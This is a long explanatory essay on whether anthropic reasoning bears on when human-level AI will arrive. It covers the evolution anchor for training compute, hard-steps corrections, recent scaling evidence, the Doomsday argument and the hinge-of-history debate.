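The absence of visible aliens is evidence about how often intelligence arises and whether it later expands, but none of these views lets us use it to estimate when human-level AI will arrive. Hanson's original argument allows our descendants a million years to begin expanding, and the grabby model allows them about ten million. On those timescales, the sky should look the same whether civilisations typically build human-level AI ten years or ten thousand years after reaching our stage.

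## From lucky planets to the computing power AI needs

If engineers can do at least as well as natural selection, the computation that animal brains performed over evolution is a generous estimate of what it would take to build human-level AI. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that computation in 2012, and the researcher Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in 2020. Both estimates cover only Earth, where human-level intelligence did evolve, and an engineer who reran evolution might not get the same result.

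FLOP means the total number of arithmetic operations, and FLOPS means the number performed per second. A computer running at 10^16 FLOPS performs 10^18 FLOP in 100 seconds.

### Counting the neurons

An evolutionary algorithm has to score every candidate it generates, and scoring usually takes most of the computation. Scoring intelligence would plausibly require simulating each candidate's brain as it develops, learns and thinks. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count neurons instead of animals. Their simulation would cover only the last billion years, which is longer than nervous systems have existed.

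There are about 10^19 insects, and if each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, they would have 10^24 in total. This estimate is deliberately high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons. Shulman and Bostrom add a factor of ten for birds, mammals, reptiles and small water animals, which makes 10^25 neurons alive at any time. Humans add little to the total, since before farming there were fewer than 10^7 people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.

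The computing power needed depends on how closely the computer imitates each neuron. The table uses the figures Shulman and Bostrom list and assumes that the computer simulates a billion years of evolution in one year.

| Model of the neuron | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS for the whole simulation | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that treat groups of neurons together | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
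| Very simple single neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Neurons divided into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS, or roughly 10^38 to 10^51 FLOP over the year. The top of the range matches the table, but the bottom is a thousand times lower than the figure implied by their neuron model that needs the least computation.

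When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer managed 10^16 FLOPS, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster about every 6.7 years. A century at that rate would multiply computing power by about 10^15, which is enough to reach only the bottom of their range. Anyone who hopes to rerun evolution therefore needs a method far more efficient than natural selection.

An engineer could probably rerun evolution with less computation than nature used. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, much of natural selection goes into contests between immune systems and parasites, and lineages get stuck on designs that no small change improves. An engineer could avoid these problems and give the candidates a series of gradually harder intelligence tests. But Shulman and Bostrom don't know whether this would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, so the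 estimate cannot show that rerunning evolution will soon be feasible.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" AI model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used six biological comparisons, or anchors, to estimate how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods. The largest is the evolution anchor, which assumes that training would take as much computation as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons.

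Cotra dates the first neurons to about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. For most of that time, she thinks, the average ancestor was tiny, so she uses the nematode, a small worm, as the typical animal. She assumes 10^21 of them alive at any time, each performing 10^4 FLOPS:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOPS = 10^41 FLOP.

Today's seven billion people, at Cotra's 10^15 FLOPS each, perform nearly as much computation per second as all those worms, but the human population has been this large for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary time.

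Cotra's total is within a factor of about three of the simulation in the table above that needs the least computing power. The agreement is partly luck, because the two estimates count different animals, and it disappears if neurons require detailed simulation. Simulating Shulman and Bostrom's neurons with the Hodgkin-Huxley model would take about four million times as much computation as Cotra's total.

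Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10%. The research organisation Epoch AI summarises the full set as follows.

| Anchor | Median training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in one human brain up to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% |
| Model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
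| Brain-sized neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | | 10% |

The horizon is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. It ranges from one second to about 17 minutes in the short version, and from about 12 days to 32 years in the long one.

Cotra doubted that evolution was the best comparison, since using it assumes that human methods hardly improve on natural selection starting from a few dozen randomly connected cells. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, call the evolution anchor a soft upper bound on the computing power AI needs. It matters most to people who are sceptical of the smaller anchors and want a worst-case estimate.

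### The cost of a world to evolve in

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that a computer rerunning evolution would have to simulate the animals' environment as well as their neurons.

The extra computation needed depends almost entirely on how detailed the environment must be. Ahuja and Schmidt take two of Sempere's examples, the computer game Minecraft and a model of Earth's atmosphere, and estimate that running either for a billion simulated years would take at most about 4 × 10^29 FLOP. That is negligible beside 10^41, but one game of Minecraft is too small to hold 10^21 worms. If the environment received as much computation as the brains, it would have about 2 × 10^10 FLOPS for each square metre of Earth's surface, but only 10^4 FLOPS for each worm. At the other extreme, Ahuja and Schmidt describe a blogger's estimate of 10^60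 FLOP for simulating living things and their surroundings atom by atom, which assumes an unrealistically low one operation per atom per second.

Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence is the one that most resembles nature. An artificial world designed to reward abstract reasoning could be much simpler. They add that using robots in the real world would avoid the computation needed to simulate an environment, but the robots might take millions of years to repeat important developments.

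Another approach uses the energy available to set an upper limit on the total. The AI forecaster Ege Erdil started from the energy Earth receives from the Sun and the minimum energy physics requires to erase one bit of information. After rough deductions for inefficiency, he arrived at 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical limit with the efficiency of the human brain or body and got 6 × 10^40 or 2 × 10^40, slightly below Cotra's figure. These estimates limit the computation that nature performed, but not the computation needed for a rerun, because a computer may need far more energy to simulate a process than the process itself uses.

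### When one Earth is not enough

Even a perfect simulation of Earth's history might not produce human-level intelligence. The 10^41 FLOP is what evolution used on a planet where it worked. If evolution succeeds on a fraction p of planets, an engineer who simulates one planet after another needs 1/p attempts on average, at a total cost of

10^41 / p.

The computation required is 10^42 FLOP if p is one in ten, 10^61 FLOP if p is 10^−20, and 10^1041 FLOP under Hard Intelligence. Under SSA, we cannot infer from our existence which of these figures is closest to the truth, so the estimate for one planet is not an upper bound.

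This assumes that the engineer gives each planet as much time as Earth had and then starts again. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Erdil's correction uses an observation by the AI researcher John Schulman that running N separate computations and selecting one is much less useful than running one computation N times as long. The chance of completing n hard steps grows as t^n, so doubling one planet's time multiplies the chance by 2^n, while adding a second planet only doubles it.

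Hanson's grabby model has an expanding civilisation arising about once in every 10^20 planets. If the chance within one habitable window is 10^−20, a run becomes likely to succeed when it lasts long enough for t^n to make up the difference:

(longer run / window)^n = 10^20, so the run must be 10^(20/n) times as long.

The table applies the correction to Cotra's anchor. Hanson considers 3 to 12 steps plausible.

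| Hard steps (n) | Required length of run, in windows | Corrected anchor (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 | 10^61 |
| 3 | 5 million | 5 × 10^47 |
| 6 | 2,200 | 2 × 10^44 |
| 10 | 100 | 10^43 |
| 12 | 46 | 5 × 10^42 |

With ten steps, one long run takes 10^18 times less computation than separate runs of the usual length. Erdil concluded that the correction is probably no more than six orders of magnitude, which puts the anchor between 10^41 and 10^47 FLOP.

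### How far the correction can be trusted

The figure of 10^−20 comes from the grabby model and refers to civilisations that expand. If 10,000 quiet civilisations arise for each expanding one, the chance of reaching our stage is 10^−16, and with six steps the run needs to be only about 460 windows long. But if the grabby model is wrong, the correction doesn't rule out a far smaller p. With p at 10^−1000, even ten steps would require a run 10^100 windows long.

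The t^n law also holds only while every step remains hard. Once a run is long enough to make the easier steps nearly certain, more time helps only with the hardest one. If ten equally hard steps have an overall chance of 10^−20 in one window, a run needs about 200 windows for even odds of completing them, roughly twice what the formula gives. If nine of the steps instead take ten windows each on average, the tenth must take about 28,000 on average to give the same overall chance, and even odds require a run of about 19,000 windows. We cannot tell from the dates of the steps which case is ours. Erdil's formula therefore gives something close to the shortest run needed for a given n.

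Another problem is that Cotra's anchor starts with the first neurons, while the hard-steps model covers the whole history of life. An engineer who starts with simulated neurons has already skipped the origin of life and of complex cells. Only the later hard steps matter, and there may be just one. If so, t^n becomes t, and one long run is no better than two separate runs half as long.

The correction can still be moderate in that case, because the skipped steps account for part of the improbability. Suppose there were four equally hard steps with a combined chance of 10^−20, and only the last came after the first neurons. That last step would have about one chance in 420,000 of happening in 600 million years. An engineer would need about 290,000 repetitions for even odds, which raises the anchor to about 3 × 10^46 FLOP. This is within Erdil's six orders of magnitude, but only because the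 example spreads the difficulty evenly. If the last step accounts for most of the 10^−20, the correction is again close to twenty orders of magnitude.

Erdil also argued that no correction may be needed. Hard steps should be about 300 million years apart on average, and he thinks everything relevant to general intelligence developed in the last 10 million years, which is too short a time for a hard step. This repeats the earlier argument about apes and humans, and it fails in the same way if many animals could have taken the step long before one did.

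Long runs are also useless on a planet that has reached a dead end, such as a nervous system that can't be extended to human level. The engineer would do better to start a new planet. If the engineer could recognise when a step was complete, she would not need one long run. She could save the simulated planet at that point, run many copies at once, and continue from the first copy to complete the next step. On average this takes the same total computation as one long run, but much less time. However, nobody knows what a useful step would look like in an animal such as a worm.

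### What AI's own record adds

AI researchers train neural networks, mostly on text that people wrote, by gradually adjusting the networks to reduce their errors. The results are evidence about how hard intelligence is to engineer, and researchers obtained them without rerunning evolution on a simulated planet.

Training the language model GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and training Google's PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 in 2022. By September 2025, the largest published estimate for a training run was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Cotra's evolution anchor is 200 trillion times that estimate.

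Cotra's figures assume 2020 methods, and researchers have since found ways to get more from each operation. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts this improvement at a factor of three per year. Over five years that compounds to a factor of about 240, so the run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would be equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. This is more than Cotra's median for a human lifetime, about a thousandth of her median for a short-horizon neural network, and about a trillionth of the evolution anchor. The factor of three applies to models like today's, and there is no reason to expect the same improvement in a simulation of evolving worms.

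The research organisation METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The tasks are mostly in software. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (2026) gives an early version of Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, and considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer. Cotra had expected short-horizon models to be useful for tasks such as customer service, routine coding and looking up research papers. Two working days of software engineering is well beyond those examples, though it doesn't cover everything people can do.

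This evidence is free of the selection effect that undermines the evolutionary argument. If neural networks had stopped improving at the size of GPT-3, people would have been here to see it, as they were when many earlier approaches to AI failed, whereas nobody could have watched evolution fail to produce observers on Earth. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone in 2020 gave results like METR's a 50% chance of appearing by now if workable algorithms are easy to find, and a 1% chance if they are extremely rare. The results should multiply that person's odds in favour of the first view by 50. The fact that humans evolved can't shift the odds this way, because human observers were certain to find it true under either view.

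It counts especially against one half of Hard Intelligence, the claim that workable algorithms are rare and hard to reach by small improvements. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that the scaling laws, which predict how performance improves as models use more computation, have mostly held since 2020. The other half, that almost no planets evolve human-level intelligence, could still be true.

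### Learning from evolution's results

The obvious reply is that these models learned from text, which contains the language, knowledge and reasoning of people whose brains evolved. Some of the 10^41 FLOP that Cotra attributes to evolution went into producing those people. Because the models copy results of evolution's search, their small training runs do not show that the search itself was small.

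Systems that learn without human examples give some idea of the difference those examples make. OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2 mainly by playing against itself, for what Cotra estimates was about 200 human lifetimes of experience, and became very good at that one game. GPT-3 trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of reading and could produce passable text on almost any subject. The comparison is loose because the systems differ in size and design, but it suggests that much of GPT-3's generality came from the text.

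How much this weakens the evidence depends on the question. The success of language models is almost worthless for estimating how often planets evolve intelligence, since text exists only where intelligence has already evolved. But their reliance on text is no reason to discount that success when estimating how hard AI is to build. Engineers on Earth already have the text, as would engineers on any planet where a literate species got as far as building computers, so they do not need to know how hard AI would have been to build without it.

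The reply is stronger for abilities that people have but do not write down. Cotra suggests that a transformative model may need abilities that natural selection developed over many generations, such as learning a new skill from little experience. GPT-3 was trained on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime, which suggests that it did not gain the ability to learn quickly from that text. Babies may also be born with a sense of faces, objects and the structure of language that a model has to acquire from data. If one of these abilities took a hard step to evolve and AI still lacks it, the success of current models is little evidence of how much computing power AI would need to acquire it. Longer tasks are a partial test, because a system that works on something unfamiliar for days has to learn as it goes.

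### How the anchors have fared

Cotra's overall forecast in 2020 put the median date for transformative AI at around 2050. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that this no longer seems plausible, although it credits her with expecting progress to come from ever larger training runs. It attributes the error mainly to algorithmic progress being faster than she assumed. Cotra relied largely on a study of image classifiers, but assumed slower progress than the study found because narrow benchmarks are easier for researchers to optimise for. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part than on any other.

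The article relies on John Crox's 2025 report card on Tom Davidson's later version of the model. Both Cotra and Davidson expected effective computation, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, to grow about 3.6-fold per year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Algorithms improved by about 200% per year instead of the expected 30%. When Crox used the observed rates, Davidson's median moved from 2043 to 2030.

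Over five years, the difference between the two growth rates compounds to a factor of about 230. That is enough to move a forecast based on the smaller anchors by many years, but it closes little of the gap to the evolution anchor. The article also finds that keeping only the human brain anchor, with a horizon of hours to days, would hardly change the forecast, because the largest and smallest anchors roughly cancel out.

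Other critics objected to the anchors themselves. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, wanted to discard them because he expected new kinds of algorithm to make the calculation irrelevant. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, kept the framework but cut the weight of the evolution anchor to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that no shift since 2020 has been as radical as the one Yudkowsky expected, but that he was right to expect AI sooner than Cotra forecast.

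None of this tests whether 10^41 FLOP would be enough to evolve human-level intelligence from simulated worms, because nobody has tried anything close to it. If developers reach human level with 10^30 FLOP, the evolution anchor will have been a true upper bound on what AI needed, even if rerunning evolution with 10^41 FLOP would nearly always fail. If they stall short of human level, the anchor gives little reason to think more computation will be enough, because the selection effect leaves open how many planets evolution needed.

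## The Doomsday argument and the claim that our time would be too special

The Doomsday argument is based on our position among all the humans who will ever live, rather than our position in the history of life, as in the evolutionary arguments. A typical human should not expect to be among the very first, and this seems to count against a future in which trillions of people come after us. Brandon Carter, who also devised the hard-steps model, introduced the argument with the philosopher John Leslie.

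The Doomsday argument may seem to bear on AI, because human-level AI might end humanity, replace it or help it spread to other stars. According to a related argument, AI is unlikely to arrive soon, because we would then be living at an implausibly important moment in history.

### The argument from birth rank

Number all humans in order of birth. Your number, k, is your birth rank, and for people alive today it is roughly 60 billion. Let N be the total number of humans who will ever live. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), with all humans as the reference class, you are equally likely to have any rank from 1 to N, so

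P(k | N) = 1/N if N ≥ k, and 0 if N < k.

Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, compares a total of 200 billion people with one of 200 trillion. Your rank is a thousand times as likely if the total is 200 billion. If you began by thinking the two totals equally credible, the probability of the smaller one is now

(1/2 × 1/(2×10^11)) / (1/2 × 1/(2×10^11) + 1/2 × 1/(2×10^14)) = 1000/1001,

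or 99.9%. If you began with only 1% on the smaller total, you should now have about 91% on it. You would have to start at about one in a thousand to end up undecided.

The calculation shifts whatever probabilities you already had towards smaller totals, without reference to any particular disaster. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) distinguishes this shift, which is Leslie's version of the argument, from the astrophysicist Richard Gott's rule, which predicts how long something will last from its age alone.

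People sometimes state the argument as a confidence limit instead. Whatever N is, 99% of all humans have a rank above N/100, so with a rank of about 10^11 we should be 99% confident that N is below 10^13. Lampton (2019), in *Doomsday*, attributes the argument's mathematical flaw to this kind of frequentist reasoning or to faulty Bayesian inference, and concludes that it has no predictive power. The criticism of the confidence limit is fair, because the limit leaves out prior probabilities. Someone with good reason to think a total of 200 trillion people is ten thousand times as likely as 200 billion should still favour the larger total by ten to one after the shift. But Olum's calculation includes the prior probabilities, so it fails only if the factor 1/N is wrong.

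### Does our existence cancel the shift?

Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), the factor 1/N is only half of the calculation. Your existence is a thousand times as likely to occur in a history with a thousand times as many people, so you should first multiply the probability of each total by N. Learning your rank then divides it by N, and

N × 1/N = 1.

The probabilities return to where they started. Dennis Dieks first made this reply, and Olum defends it.

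Olum's defence uses a variant of God's Coin Toss in which the experimenter has a large pool of volunteers. If she draws people at random, ten on heads and a thousand on tails, being in a room is evidence for tails, and the SIA answers are right. If she instead guarantees you a place whichever way the coin falls, being in a room isn't evidence for either result, and the SSA answers are right. The Doomsday argument treats your existence like the guaranteed place. Olum objects that the guarantee cannot apply to everyone, since on tails at least 990 of the thousand people are there only because the coin landed tails.

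He also points out a jump in the probabilities under SSA. Suppose tails creates ten billion people, and heads creates some smaller number that you know. Before you look at your room number, the probability of heads is 1/2 if heads creates at least one person, but zero if it creates nobody. Under SIA, the probability declines smoothly to zero as the number of people created by heads gets smaller.

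SIA has another problem besides the presumptuous philosopher. Leslie gives the example of Marochnik's theory that planets exist only around stars at a particular distance from the centre of the Galaxy. If we then found the Sun at that distance, most people would count it as a success for the theory. Under SIA, the theory is at first much less probable than a rival on which planets are everywhere, because it implies fewer observers, and the discovery only makes the two equally probable. Olum accepts this and admits that it is counterintuitive. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* finds several arguments for SIA flawed or inconclusive, and concludes that anyone who wants to reject the Doomsday argument needs a different reason.

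Olum answers the presumptuous philosopher objection by suggesting that a theory of a very large universe may deserve a lower prior, in proportion to the size it proposes. That would cancel SIA's preference for large populations. But if we lowered the prior for large human populations for the same reason, the factor of 1/N would remain, and the Doomsday shift would return. The suggestion therefore helps only if there is some reason to apply it to the universe and not to humanity's future.

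### Neal's conditioning and the reply to it

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, reaches the same result as SIA by counting only the fact that someone with your memories exists. Those memories include your birth rank, so such a person can occupy only one place in the sequence of births. If at least k people are ever born, there is a tiny chance ε that the person at rank k has the rest of your memories, and the people born later make no difference to it. The likelihood is therefore

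ε if N ≥ k, and 0 if N < k.

It is the same for 200 billion people as for 200 trillion. Your rank rules out totals smaller than k and does nothing else.

*Anthropics*, a blog post, objects that Neal's method is inconsistent over time, because you can predict which way your probabilities will move. Suppose there is either one copy of you or a hundred identical copies, with equal probability. Someone with your memories exists in both cases, so under the method you start at 50% for each. Each copy then sees a long random number. Somebody is about a hundred times as likely to see the number you saw if there are a hundred copies, so whatever the number is, you end up 99% sure that there are a hundred. You could have predicted this before seeing the number. Neal restricts the method to universes too small for anyone to have an exact duplicate, which excludes the example, but that restriction is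 hard to justify if the universe may be infinite.

Brewer and colleagues put the factor 1/N back, because Full Indexical Conditioning also requires Alice to be the one selected. With all humans as the reference class, the likelihood is

ε × 1/N if N ≥ k, and 0 if N < k.

The number of observers, N, does not cancel out here as it did in the earlier estimate of how common life is, because Alice's birth rank fixes her place. If she left her rank out of her description, she could fill any of N places, which would add a factor of N, but that factor would disappear once she took her rank into account.

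Brewer and colleagues therefore accept the Doomsday shift, though they describe it as a mild reduction in the probability that a very large number of people will ever live. A thousandfold reduction is mild only for someone who already has strong evidence about humanity's future.

### Who counts as a person

Neal mainly objects that the answer depends on the reference class. The class might include only *Homo sapiens*, or also all extinct humans, or also the other great apes. If apes' membership depended on their intelligence, research on whether they can learn language would change our estimate of humanity's chances of colonising the galaxy. The argument reverses if we sample communities of thinkers instead of individuals. There were many communities in the past, there is one today, and there would be many again if civilisation collapsed. A civilisation that spread through the galaxy would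 probably stay in touch and remain a single community, so a typical community would be more likely to belong to a history in which humanity spreads.

In a simpler case from Olum, a coin toss creates ten humans on heads, and ten humans and 990 chimpanzees on tails. You find that you are human. Heads is then about 99% likely if the reference class includes chimpanzees and 50% likely if it doesn't. The probability therefore depends on a question about chimpanzees' minds, even though you already know you aren't a chimpanzee.

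Brewer and colleagues reply that different classes answer different questions. Let N_S be the total number of *Homo sapiens*, N_H the total for the whole genus *Homo*, and f the fraction of the genus that is *Homo sapiens*. Then

f × 1/N_S = 1/N_H.

Alice can run one Doomsday argument for her species and another for her genus. Her evidence favours a small species, a small genus and a genus in which her species makes up a large share. More members of her genus than of her species were born before her, so the argument for the genus allows for more future births, but it counts births across the whole genus.

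This works if Alice's beliefs about f are independent of her beliefs about N_S, but often they won't be. Suppose we widen the class to include animals and know that 10^15 of them will live whatever happens to humanity. The likelihood of a human total of N_S is then 1/(N_S + 10^15), and the advantage of 200 billion humans over 200 trillion falls from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 1.2. Including these animals almost removes the Doomsday shift, so the choice of class still affects estimates of how many humans are to come.

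Neal explains that the existence of many other intelligent species can also cancel the Doomsday argument's shift towards early extinction. If we know how their populations vary, then under the self-sampling assumption (SSA) we are more likely to belong to a populous species, which offsets the shift. If we don't know how long such species typically last, our early birth rank is evidence that most of them are short-lived. Olum finds it strange that humanity's prospects should depend on civilisations too far away ever to affect us.

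### Trouble with random sampling

The sampling rule gives odd results in other settings. Neal imagines that an asteroid is about to kill everyone and that you are alone on an island on the far side of the world from the impact, so you will be the last human to die. By the logic of the Doomsday argument, you should now suspect that historians have greatly exaggerated the number of people who ever lived, since being the last human is less surprising if there have been fewer humans.

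Brewer and colleagues accept the inference but expect it to have little effect, because Alice would have far better evidence about past populations than anyone has about future ones. They think the last survivor has misleading data. They make the same point with Monaco. Someone born there who knew nothing about the populations of countries might wrongly conclude that Monaco probably has more people than the United States, but few people are in that position.

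This reply is reasonable for Monaco, but it is less convincing when the sampling rule seems to give people control over events they cannot influence. Olum imagines that a nearby star has a 90% chance of exploding, which would cause destruction on Earth but not kill everyone. Humanity makes a firm plan to colonise space only if the star explodes. Suppose there would be 200 trillion people in total if it explodes and 200 billion if it does not. Under SSA, our early birth ranks reduce the probability of an explosion from 90% to under 1%. The plan would lower the probability just as much if the star had already exploded or failed to, but its light had not yet reached us. Bostrom argues that such results are less absurd than they look, while Olum thinks it is easier to reject the reasoning behind them.

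Critics also question whether any sampling takes place. In the fishing example, the net lets small fish escape, but nothing comparable picked you out of all past and future humans. *Antropocentric Bias* argues that this anthropic reasoning fails to connect with ordinary selection effects in statistics. Brewer and colleagues answer that equal probabilities do not require a random mechanism. They picture a professor who writes a program to draw conclusions from its user's memories and cannot predict which of the N observers will use it. But a professor alive today could rule out many of them, since nobody born in the year 5000 can use the program now. The factor 1/N requires a professor who does not know the date, and Neal and Olum would say that such a professor should also be unsure whether any particular user will exist.

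### What birth rank implies about AI

Even if we accept the Doomsday argument's probability shift, it shows only that our reference class is probably small. *An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning* (2020) notes that the argument does not explain why the number of future humans is limited. They might go extinct or evolve into something else. To draw conclusions about AI, we also need assumptions about how AI would affect the number of people and whether AI systems belong to our reference class.

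Many people expect AI systems to be observers. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) suggests that if technological civilisations commonly build machine intelligences that outlast them, a random observer in a large universe may be more likely to be artificial than biological. The table shows how likely our birth rank is in four possible futures, relative to the first, assuming that no AI system has been an observer so far.

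| Future | Relative likelihood if AI observers count | Relative likelihood if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity ends at 200 billion people, with no successors | 1 | 1 |
| AI replaces humanity at 200 billion people, and 200 trillion AI observers follow | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| Humanity reaches 200 trillion people, with few AI observers | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Humanity reaches 200 trillion people, alongside 200 trillion AI observers | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

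Suppose that AI kills everyone and leaves no observers behind. The Doomsday argument favours this future over one with 200 trillion people, but it equally favours any other disaster that leaves the same total number of people who ever live. So if you thought AI was twice as likely as a pandemic to end humanity at that point, the argument gives you no reason to change that ratio.

If AI systems count as observers, the Doomsday argument is evidence against a future in which they take over and form a huge population, because nearly all observers would then be artificial and we would be among the few who are not. Brewer and colleagues make a similar but more general point, that being a conscious human is weak evidence that humans make up a large share of all conscious beings. The same reasoning counts equally against a future in which people and conscious machines flourish together.

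If AI observers don't count, the Doomsday argument treats an AI takeover the same as extinction, because the total number of humans is small in both cases. The same is true of a peaceful change in which our descendants gradually stop being human. Neal considers descendants who put computers in their brains before colonising the galaxy. If the implants exclude them from the reference class, the Doomsday argument no longer counts against their colonising it. He thinks it ridiculous that a decision about whom to call human should affect a forecast of what they will do.

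The Doomsday argument doesn't show when AI will reach human-level intelligence, even if we assume that AI will end humanity. Olum's figures imply about 140 million births a year. At that rate, humanity would reach 200 billion total births in about a thousand years. The argument strongly favours an end by then over an end after 200 trillion births, but our birth rank is only about three times as likely if humanity ends within twenty years as it is if humanity ends in a thousand. Almost any evidence about AI itself could outweigh a factor that small.

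Under SIA or Neal's conditioning, every entry in the table would be 1. SIA can still support pessimism about the future, but because it takes the empty sky as evidence of a late filter, not because of our birth rank.

### Living at an unusually influential time

In 2011, the philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live during "the hinge of history", a dangerous and decisive few centuries after which our descendants could spread through the galaxy. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) examines two views that might support this claim. The first is that humanity is passing through a period of unusually high extinction risk, which began with nuclear weapons. The second is that people will soon invent a technology, usually thought to be AI that surpasses humans, that lets those alive at the time fix their values for the rest of history.

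MacAskill measures how influential a time is by how much good someone could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly at that time, rather than investing them. This matters for people who want to help the distant future and are deciding whether to spend now or save. Money that earns 5% a year above inflation grows about 17,000-fold in two centuries, so spending now makes sense only if present opportunities are exceptionally good.

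He argues that they probably are not good enough. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* calls his main arguments the base rate argument and the inductive argument. The base rate argument starts from SSA. In a passage that Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, quotes, MacAskill supposes that humanity settles 0.1% of the Galaxy's stars and that a trillion trillion people are still to come. The prior probability that we are among the million most influential of them is then

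10^6 / 10^24 = 10^−18,

or one in a million trillion. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, a blog post from 2019 that became the chapter, he reached a less extreme figure by counting centuries. He gave civilisation a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, which makes an expected million centuries to come, and put the prior that ours is the most influential at one in a million.

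If AI will settle how the rest of history goes, the people who build it are far more influential than nearly everyone else who will ever live. Being alive at the same time as them would be a remarkable coincidence, and this looks like an argument against AI arriving soon.

### Mogensen's objection to the prior

Mogensen replies that the figure of 10^−18 assumes humanity will survive. Parfit thought our time was decisive because humanity might not survive. On MacAskill's definition, someone who knew that we live at the hinge of history would have no reason to reduce the risk of extinction this century, since the definition already includes a vast future.

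If the size of the future is uncertain, we have to average over the possibilities. Let N now be the number of people still to come, counted in millions. Under SSA, the prior probability of being among the million most influential is the expected value of 1/N. It is tempting to use 1 divided by the expected value of N instead, as the 2019 post appears to do with centuries, but the two can differ enormously. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last. That possibility alone contributes

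0.1 × 1/7,700 ≈ 1.3 × 10^−5,

which is thirteen orders of magnitude more than MacAskill's figure.

The correction is right, but the increase in the prior comes entirely from the case in which nobody follows us. One person in 7,700 is then among the million most influential because there are so few people to compare with. If humanity has a trillion trillion more people, the prior is still 10^−18. Mogensen's calculation therefore removes the objection to thinking that humanity may end in our time, but someone who expects us to survive and shape a vast future still has to explain why we are so unusual.

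### Evidence against a low prior

Ordinary evidence can overcome a low prior. Someone who wins a lottery with a hundred million tickets had a one in a hundred million chance of winning, but can be confident of having won after checking the number twice. The check is strong evidence because people very rarely misread a losing ticket as a winning one.

Much of the evidence about our own influence is just as easy to get. We live before anyone has settled another star. In a history with 10^24 people, perhaps 10^11 live that early. If the million most influential people are all among them, learning that we are early raises the probability that we belong to that million from 10^−18 to

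10^6 / 10^11 = 10^−5.

If there is only a 10% chance that the most influential people live that early, the result is 10^−6, still a trillion times the starting figure. Many of them plausibly do, because early choices can affect everyone who comes later. For the same reason, Mogensen finds it surprising that influence should increase over time. The remaining probability is low mainly because it refers to individuals. MacAskill gives the example of a farmer in the Central African Republic who has no access to the opportunities that might make our time influential. Our time could still be the hinge of history if only a million of the billions of people alive today had that access.

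The rest of the argument depends on how often people have equally good reasons to think their own time decisive but are wrong. If that happened in one century out of ten, such reasons would favour the claim by a factor of at most ten. According to Mogensen, the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 case rests mainly on nuclear weapons being the first technology to make extinction more likely from human action than from nature. This separates our time from earlier centuries, but not from later ones that might face greater dangers.

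MacAskill accepts that there are strong arguments for thinking this century is unusually influential, but judges that they are not strong enough to make the hinge of history claim likely. That judgement is hard to check because, as *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* points out, the chapter doesn't really give numbers for his prior or his final probability.

MacAskill's inductive argument does not depend on random sampling. A well-educated European in 1600 knew little about the size of the future or how to influence it, and held moral beliefs that MacAskill considers badly mistaken. People in 1920 and 1970 were also worse placed than we are. If influence has risen with knowledge, it will probably keep rising, and later generations will have better opportunities than ours. Mogensen objects that the argument relies mainly on our being unusually influential compared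 with people in the past, which should already be improbable under SSA. He also finds the line between spending and investing unclear. MacAskill allows that people in 1600 might have had a lasting effect on values through religion, yet he counts efforts to increase the number of altruists today as investment.

### Why typicality does not delay AI

Anyone who uses SSA to argue against our influence must also apply it to the size of the future. A birth rank of 60 billion is about five trillion times as likely if 200 billion people will ever live as it is if 10^24 will. If typicality is such strong evidence, the natural conclusion is that the vast future will not happen. Someone who uses SIA to avoid that conclusion can still expect a vast future, but must then accept that we are extraordinarily early in it.

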